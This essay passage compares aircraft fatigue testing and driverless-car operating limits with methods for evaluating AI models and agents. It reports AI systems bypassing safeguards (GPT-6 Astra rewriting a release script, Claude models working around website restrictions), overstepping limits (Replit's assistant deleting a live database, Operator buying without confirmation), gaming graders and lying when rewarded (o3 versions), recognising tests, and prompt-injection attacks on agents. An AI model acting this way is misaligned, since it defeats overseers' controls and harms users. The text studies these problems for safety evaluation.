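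Changes in use still mattered. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations may be better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a typical error of only a factor of 1.2. This figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, so it measures the quality of the simulated conditions but not the effect of changes in how people use the model. It also covers only disallowed content, which excludes calculator hacking. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The method has probably improved, but a developer who keeps rebuilding the test has trouble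 accumulating the long record that makes engineers trust a scatter factor.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with the private conversations. In 64 per cent of cases, the public version correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given behaviour, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

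These results are surprisingly good given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about two-thirds of their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the sample at about the rate OpenAI had seen in use. Across five models, 95 per cent of the estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could use such estimates to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to enforce a precise limit.

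For six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with AI agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, the errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little work by AI agents, so it has the same weakness as a load spectrum from an executive aircraft that flies only in good weather.

### What replay misses

Like other small tests, a replay misses failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest favouring conversations that are likely to cause failures, an approach similar to importance sampling. This would help only if the old conversations can provoke the failure.

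The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses later turns, where a real conversation with the new model might develop differently than it did with the old one. Simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, so this limit may matter little for ordinary chat.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because one run can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. To check the result, they had another model compare real and simulated runs and pick the real one. It chose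 the simulated run 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

OpenAI later used this technique to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra met a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code, and rewrote the release script to get around it. The comparison is good evidence that Astra seriously misbehaves less often than Sol in this sort of work. OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people give agents different tasks. The replay also regenerates only the final turn, starting from a situation that earlier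 models and their users had reached, so it cannot show what would happen if Astra had made the earlier decisions too.

New kinds of use cause a similar difficulty, because there are no old conversations to replay when a company gives a model a new tool or the model becomes capable enough for work it wasn't given before. Aircraft engineers meet this problem when an operator flies an old type of aircraft on new missions, and they can measure the loads again. Schijve leaves open how far a test should allow for use beyond the design specification, including abuse.

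Dishonesty is also harder to detect than a broken specimen. A grading model has to judge whether a reply was dishonest, and for some behaviours it relies on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if that reasoning indicates that the model did not believe it. If a later model stopped writing down its doubts, its measured rate of fabrication would fall even if it was no more honest.

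### Loads that look for weak points

People who want a model to break its rules adapt to its refusals, whereas loads on metal do not adapt to how the metal responds. Past conversations include some of these people's attempts, but those attempts responded to the old model's answers and exploited its weaknesses. Replaying them on a new model shows whether the old attacks still work, but not what the same people would have tried next against the new model.

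A fixed set of attacks has the same limitation. OpenAI tested Astra on prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores were to be expected because the prompts were designed to break models like them. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, so practice against the same attacker is unlikely to fully explain Astra's good score. But the test does not show how Astra would perform against attacks designed for it.

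OpenAI therefore also uses attackers that adjust their approach as a conversation goes on. It scores the model by the number of attempts the attacker may make, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. A developer who reports a single failure rate per attempt can give a very different impression. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios and against Sol in 27 per cent. If every scenario were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, the figure for Astra would correspond to a success rate $p$ per attempt given by

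$$1-(1-p)^{15} = 0.085, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.006.$$

Failure rates of 0.6 per cent and 8.5 per cent would both describe the same model, although the first sounds much safer. Even the higher figure applies only to attackers who stop after 15 tries, and the attacks came from a fixed collection of 1,810.

Past conversations can help a developer estimate the loads that ordinary users will put on a model, but they are a poor guide to how much effort and skill attackers will bring. Developers can instead attack their own models and record how hard it is to succeed. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many different requests. It planned to keep running its automated attacks after release because outsiders would keep searching too.

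## Keeping use within tested conditions: driverless cars and AI agents

Developers cannot test a system under every condition, but they can restrict its use to conditions they have tested. Engineers do this when they post a weight limit on an old bridge. The developer of a learned system can list the conditions in which tests have shown it to be safe, forbid its use in any others, and add to the list only when new evidence supports it. Makers of driverless cars have gone furthest with this approach.

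A driverless car's *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions in which its driving system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from the engineering body SAE International. The conditions can include places, times of day, weather and types of road. The entry *operational design domain* in an online vocabulary of transport terms gives the example of a system that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there is no construction.

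A system may be unsafe even in the conditions it was designed for, so its developer needs evidence that it is safe in them. Guidance from the University of York adds three requirements. The car must drive safely within the listed conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then either hand control to a human or reach a safe state. A developer who cannot show that the car is safe in the listed conditions may have to shorten the list. The second requirement has no counterpart in the Goodman envelope, because a designer calculates in advance whether the stresses on a part fall inside it. A car must detect that it is leaving its domain while driving, using the sensors and software whose reliability is in question.

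California enforces these limits with permits. A company tests first with a human driver in the car, then without one, before offering rides to the public. An analysis for the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit for the first stage and six for the second. Cruise had lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. New rules require 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars, as well as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use (California Insider, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

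Fifty thousand miles is a weak test. By the $3/n$ limit, driving that far without an injury crash would show only that a car has fewer than 60 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers on comparable streets have about 4. The test miles can expose a very bad system, but the evidence that a system is good has to come from the safety case or from careful use on a small scale.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expanded in this gradual way. Until November 2025, its California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and most of the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then approved a larger domain that included San Diego and Sacramento, though Waymo still needed a second agency to approve an updated passenger safety plan.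 The domain can also shrink for a few hours. According to Sierra Daily News, new rules let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, and a company that does not comply may lose its permit.

### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo's driving software relies on machine learning, and the most visible evidence for its safety is a count of crashes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

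| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

That is roughly 180 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,020. The figures include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault.

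The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark, which Waymo built from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, Waymo weighted each district by how much its own cars drive there. It then raised the injury figure, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about three-quarters instead of 82 per cent. Waymo made no such correction to the airbag figures, and they show the same reduction, so the result does not depend on the correction.

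A tougher objection is that the benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's cars may be much safer than the average driver but only somewhat safer than a sober, attentive one. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired, so the crash rate for unimpaired driving can't be calculated.

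Waymo did this analysis itself. It used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, published the data, and followed the methods of peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). For an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports of individual crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo found.

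The two analyses agree less closely on individual cities. In San Francisco, where Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes (90 per cent), the outside study found a reduction of only 35 per cent in all reportable crashes. In Austin it found 4 per cent more crashes, though over few miles. The researchers also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because the rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates, because those companies do not volunteer their mileage.

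It is much harder to establish a driverless fleet's death rate than its injury rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of driving it would take. The American rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the reasoning behind the $3/n$ limit, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its own rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before they put cars on sale.

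Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the first of these distances, and it drove most of them long after it began carrying passengers. At the average American rate, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record of no deaths could barely be distinguished from chance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide for taxis on city streets. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a conclusion about deaths and does not list them separately from serious injuries.

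Waymo has tried to fill the gap by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but they cannot be used to estimate deaths from mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

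The record also pools many versions of the software. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part to compare. Both points are fair, but each new release starts with no miles of its own, so the record is evidence of that release's safety only to the extent that the release resembles earlier ones.

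### The freeway withdrawal

The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles on them. It had started carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. Its excellent record came from slower roads with different hazards, much as the good record of the design used for the Dee Bridge came from shorter spans.

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars were involved in 13 incidents at construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The company stopped freeway rides in May. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, which were to avoid freeways until they had new software.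 It resumed freeway service later that year.

After the repair, three Waymo cars still drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

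The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. It kept serving city streets and testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. With staff behind the wheel, Waymo can collect that evidence without exposing road workers to an unsupervised car.

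The police manoeuvre may be a condition that nobody had listed, but construction zones were already known. They appear in the vocabulary's standard example of what a domain can exclude, and Waymo had issued a recall over them five months before. Excluding construction zones only works if the car can tell when it has reached one, and these cars sometimes could not. A ban on all freeways also rules out a great many miles that the cars handled well, but it is easier to apply because a car can tell from a map where a freeway begins.

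The November closure also shows a weakness in counting trials. The $3/n$ limit assumes that failures are independent, but three cars made the same mistake at the same place, presumably for the same reason. When thousands of cars run the same software, a million fleet miles may provide much less information than a million independent miles.

Regulators shrank the domain before anybody was hurt because they could see warning signs that the crash statistics left out, such as thirteen construction-zone incidents in spring and three cars in one closure in autumn. The harder decision was when to widen the domain again after the first repair. If cars had been entering closures once every 100,000 freeway miles (an invented figure), they would have had to drive 300,000 miles without entering one before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all.

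### Drawing the same limits around an agent

An operational design domain for an AI agent would mainly list the tools the agent can use, its permissions (what it may read, change or send), how long it may run and how much it may spend, with few physical conditions. For example, an online shop's agent might be able to look up orders and issue refunds, while the payment system rejects any refund above $50 and caps the daily total at $1,000. The shop would then know, without testing the model, that it cannot lose more than $1,000 a day in refunds, however badly the agent behaves.

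The cap on refunds gives the shop an advantage over Waymo, since nothing comparable limits the damage a moving car can do. But the cap limits only the money paid out in refunds, and the agent might still send one customer's address to another. To say how often that happens, the shop needs tests and a record, and most of the reasons Waymo's record was informative do not apply to the shop.

Streets vary enormously, but Waymo's cars always do the same job of taking people from one place to another without hitting anything. Miles are a natural measure of how much of that job a car has done. A general-purpose agent, by contrast, may do jobs as different as reconciling accounts and reorganizing a database. If a customer can switch each of ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and some tools are dangerous only when combined. For example, an agent that can read private files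 could leak them by message only if it can also send messages. Engineers can draw the Goodman line through two measured points and use it for every mixture of steady and varying stress in between, but no known rule predicts how an agent will behave with two tools from tests with each one alone.

Small changes in an agent's surroundings can also affect whether it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by changing the order of the fields a database returns, or by having a user write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". There are too many such details for an operator to list them all as conditions.

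Running time needs a limit of its own. Suppose tests show that an agent breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 hours of work. If the risk stays constant, a 50-hour task has a

$$1-(0.999)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

chance of including a violation. If all the tests lasted an hour, though, nobody knows that the risk stays constant. The agent may lose track of its instructions by the thirtieth hour, and the estimate would then be as unreliable as a fatigue limit from tests that stopped too soon.

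Crashes are also unusually easy to count. They dent metal and open airbags, and the law requires companies to report them. Even so, the IIHS researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reports as not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and they call their method of reading each one unsustainable as fleets grow. An agent that quietly copies the wrong file leaves nothing so visible. Rabanser and colleagues write down constraints in advance, such as not exposing personal data, and have another AI model check each run for violations. They rate the worst violation in a run as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for severity and define the risk as

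$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}.$$

An agent that commits minor violations in 4 per cent of its tasks then has a risk of 0.01, the same as one that commits the most serious kind in 1 per cent. Most businesses would much rather use the first, so they would need to see frequency and severity separately, not just their product. The result also depends on the checking model detecting the violations.

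A human baseline for AI agents would be even harder to find. Police have recorded car crashes for decades and governments estimate how far people drive, but employers keep no comparable records of how often, per thousand tasks of equal difficulty, clerks send files to the wrong person or engineers delete the wrong database. Operators can compare an agent with last year's agent, but that does not show whether either is as safe as a person.

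A car's worst mistake usually harms only the people around it. Shared software weakens this limit, as the three cars in the closure showed, but a crash in Phoenix does not cause one in Austin. An agent with write access to a company's central database can damage every customer's account in one step. An operator can keep the accounts separate, as cars already are, by giving each agent access to a single account at a time, but this makes the agent less useful for work that spans many accounts.

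### When the agent can get past the limit

All of this assumes that the limits hold, and Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases in which they did not. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. In the Replit case, the rule existed only as an instruction. The assistant was still technically able to delete the database, so the rule protected the database only if the assistant followed it.

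A stricter operator would take away the ability. That works well against mistakes, but an agent pursuing a goal may look for a way around the restriction. GPT-6 Astra rewrote a release script to get around a safeguard during OpenAI's replays. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, they had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. The car on Interstate 280 also wrongly tried to get past an obstacle, but it could do so only by driving, while an agent that can write programs has many more ways to get around a restriction.

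An agent can get around some limits. If a payment system refuses purchases above $50 but sets no daily total, an agent can split a $200 purchase into four. If the agent finds an administrator's password in a file it is allowed to read, it can do things that are not on its list of permissions. Tests run within the old limits are then of little use for predicting its behaviour, because nobody tested it under the new conditions. The $1,000 daily cap on refunds holds as long as the agent cannot alter the payment system or find another way to pay, so it depends as much on the security of that system as on the agent.

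Operators can test for this by giving an agent tasks that it cannot finish within its limits, then counting how often it stops, asks for permission or tries to get around them. Trying to get around a limit should count as a failure even when it does no harm, as the DMV counted cars that entered a closure and hit nobody. A more capable model may find workarounds that its predecessor missed, so even if every permission stays the same, an operator who upgrades the model has to run the tests again.

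## When the test does not represent service

Whenever engineers set a limit from tests, they assume that the tests resemble service. The accidents of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, show how badly they can misjudge a structure's life when that assumption is wrong.

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, with its cabin pressure up to 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. This difference, the working pressure $P$, stretched the cabin's thin aluminium skin on every climb and released it on every descent, so each flight was one load cycle. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) recounts that British regulations required a cabin to withstand $1\tfrac{1}{3}P$ without permanent stretching and $2P$ without breaking.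 De Havilland designed for $2\tfrac{1}{2}P$ and tested sections of the cabin to $2P$. The company believed that a cabin which survived $2P$ undamaged would not fail from fatigue at $P$, and the Air Registration Board, which drew up the regulations, agreed. This kind of empirical design rule was risky because it inferred how long a cabin would last from how strong it was.

The Comet entered service in May 1952, just before engineers began to doubt the rule. In July 1953, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights, de Havilland started a direct test. Its engineers raised the pressure in the front section of a test cabin to $P$ about 16,000 times. A fatigue crack at a window corner ended the experiment after the section had endured 18,000 cycles, including those from earlier tests. De Havilland wanted the cabin to last 10,000 flights, so the result seemed to leave an ample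 margin.

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurized flights. Its operator, BOAC, suspended Comet services and set up a committee, which thought fire the most likely cause. Engineers made many modifications, but none to prevent fatigue in the cabin, because de Havilland's designers believed the 18,000 test cycles had ruled it out. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later G-ALYY, which had made 900 pressurized flights, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

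Government engineers at Farnborough then submerged the cabin of another Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. If they had used air, a burst would have been equivalent to a 500-pound bomb. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts, and roughly every 1,000 flights they raised the pressure to $1\tfrac{1}{3}P$. After 1,230 real flights and 1,830 simulated ones, 3,060 in all, the cabin split from a fatigue crack at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Wreckage from Elba later showed fatigue beside an aerial window in the roof. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that neither failure began at one of the square passenger windows that people often blame. Too little of G-ALYY was recovered from the sea to establish where it first broke.

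### Why the earlier test misled

The Farnborough engineers fixed strain gauges near the corners of G-ALYU's windows and estimated that the stress at the edge reached 43,000 psi at the working pressure. De Havilland's figure of 28,000 psi was an average over two or three inches of skin. The court found that the higher stress, together with what engineers already knew about the alloy, was enough to explain a failure after 3,060 cycles. The fatigue data for the metal were sound. The test section had lasted for 18,000 cycles, which was harder to explain.

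De Havilland at first doubted the new estimate. If the stress was 43,000 psi at $P$, it should have been 86,000 psi at $2P$, well above the roughly 65,000 psi at which the alloy broke. Yet the test section had survived $2P$ twice. The court's technical advisers answered that the metal at the corners had yielded, stretching permanently instead of taking on more stress. This also explained the section's long life, because de Havilland had overloaded the same section before the fatigue test, and such stretching leaves the metal in compression once the load is removed.

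A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the alloy yields at 50,000 psi. As the pressure rises to $2P$, the stress at the corner reaches 50,000 psi and stays there while the metal stretches. As the pressure falls back to zero, the metal is elastic again and the stress drops by the full 86,000 psi:

$$50{,}000 - 86{,}000 = -36{,}000 \text{ psi}.$$

Each later flight adds 43,000 psi, so the corner swings between 36,000 psi of compression and 7,000 psi of tension. In a new cabin, it would swing between zero and 43,000 psi of tension. The amplitude is the same, but the mean stress has changed from tension to compression, which makes each cycle much less damaging. G-ALYU's cabin pressure had never gone above $1\tfrac{1}{3}P$, which on the same assumptions would leave only about 7,000 psi of compression.

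The court had no doubt that this effect was real but called it "at any rate a partial explanation". The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* puts more weight on changes in the metal itself, which it describes as cold-working. On either account, the test section had become more resistant to fatigue than the Comets in service, none of which had been pressurized to $2P$. The section was also only part of a cabin, and a stiff bulkhead sealed its open end near the critical windows.

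Chance probably contributed too. According to the court's report, the lives of nominally identical structures could vary by a factor of 9 or more at such high stress. The lives of the two lost aircraft and G-ALYU differed by a factor of just over 3. Including the test section raises the factor to 20, which is a lot to attribute to chance. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer doubted that two aircraft would fail so early if 3,000 flights was a typical life, though he couldn't suggest another cause.

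A larger safety factor would not have been a dependable remedy, because the test specimen was unrepresentative. The FAA's later factors for small aircraft illustrate this. The factor for one test of part of an aluminium structure is about 7.4, which would have reduced the specimen's 18,000 cycles to a safe life of about 2,400 flights. Both lost aircraft broke up well before that. G-ALYU was a representative specimen, and applying the factor of 4.96 for a single complete structure to its 3,060 cycles gives about 620 flights, which would have taken both aircraft out of service in time.

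Engineers learned of the cabin's short life from the crashes and the tank test, without any theory. But they needed to understand local yielding to see why the earlier test had not shown it, since the permanent stretch was too small to see. Even then, a general understanding was not enough. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the court that he had known an overload might lengthen the section's life. He did not know by how much, and had judged that it did not matter because 18,000 cycles far exceeded the few hundred flights the Comets had made.

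British regulators remedied this from 1956 by requiring fatigue tests on a complete pressure cabin that had not already undergone strength tests. An engineer can follow this rule without knowing anything about yielding, although someone had to know about it to see why the rule was needed.

A test that leaves out some loads can also overstate how long a structure will last. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a test of another Comet cabin, G-ALYR, under pressure alone, without the wing loads applied to G-ALYU. Its first failure came after about twice as many cycles, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. The exact figures mean little with only two cabins to compare, but Atkinson and his colleagues concluded that simplified loads are likely to give a longer life than service does. Even G-ALYU's test left out vibration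 and the loads of take-off and landing. One of the Farnborough engineers suggested that its 3,060 cycles might be equivalent to about 2,500 in service.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Unlike an aircraft cabin in a test tank, a language model can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and it may then behave differently. If it does, the similarity principle fails, even though the tested model is identical to the released one.

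*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models did better than chance at this. Researchers can also search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested, or train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studied six models, the probe at each model's best layer gave a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

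These methods can produce very different results for the same test. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and several established tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. Monitoring models then searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how others will oversee or score its work.

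| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

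The judging model relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out a model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice it while answering. For example, the judge recognized almost all of the AIME problems as tests, but GPT-5.2 hardly ever reasoned about oversight while solving them. A model may also notice a test without writing that down, so searches of its reasoning can miss some awareness.

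The replayed conversations, which come from deployment simulation, were close to real use on all three measures. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test and sometimes misbehaves when it does not. A developer runs 10,000 test prompts without a failure, so by the $3/n$ limit the failure rate appears to be below 0.03 per cent. But if the model recognized 99 per cent of the prompts, only 100 showed how it behaves when it does not recognize a test, and the limit rises to 3 per cent. If it recognized only 5 per cent, as the judge did with replayed conversations, 9,500 prompts went unrecognized and the limit stays close to 0.03 per cent. This model is a worst case, but it shows why making a test more natural can help more than making it a hundred times longer.

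### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

A steelmaker who selected alloys by their performance on a fast, dry laboratory machine might end up with one that corroded in service. AI developers select for good scores throughout training, which can give a model the habit of working out how to score well.

During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's attempts. A model may do what its developers want, or it may do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Both behaviors produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers cannot tell from ordinary test results which one they have trained.

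In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished reward-seeking models from those that follow their leadership's preferences by changing what a model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The first copy would break the promise more often than the second if the model sought reward, and less often if it ignored the grader's supposed preference and followed the leadership's.

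The researchers applied this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, using about 300 attempts for each result.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested both versions only when the models believed that graders reward honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24 per cent in the earlier version to 9 per cent in the later one. The later version would have looked more honest, even though it was much more likely to lie when it believed that the grader would reward a finished task.

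The same tendency appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as the choice of quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, the results changed little during training. This suggests that the versions became more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to the documents in general.

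These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than others. Some models recognized that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. A low score on this measure is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in a different model. A copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

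A trait like this can spread even if no one rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

For a model, $z$ can be 1 when an attempt shows the trait and 0 when it does not, and $w$ is how strongly training copies the attempt. Bars denote averages, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the share of attempts with the trait. Suppose the trait is thinking about the grader, and a model does this in half of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. If training copied attempts in proportion to their success, the covariance would be 0.025 and the average success 0.55. The trait's share would rise by 0.025/0.55, or about 4.5 percentage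 points, in one round and reach 86 per cent after ten rounds.

Real training is more complicated, but the equation closely matched a small simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no action showed could not spread.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a framework for measuring the separate training pressures behind such changes. They predict that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick for one kind of puzzle earns rewards only on those puzzles, while working out what the grader rewards can help on any task. *Physics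 of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare.

If the prediction holds for large models, it complicates developers' usual practice of varying training so that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that variety alone can remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that shares the developers' aims. Their o3 results fit this account but do not show that variety caused the trend.

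### How much recognition changes behaviour

Recognizing a test does not have to change how a model behaves. The correct answer to a mathematics problem is the same in an exam as anywhere else, and a model that refuses to help with a crime may do so whether or not anyone is checking. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites several studies that support this. In 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only five had a gap of more than 1 per cent. In 2026 Knecht and colleagues found that models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on how they behaved.

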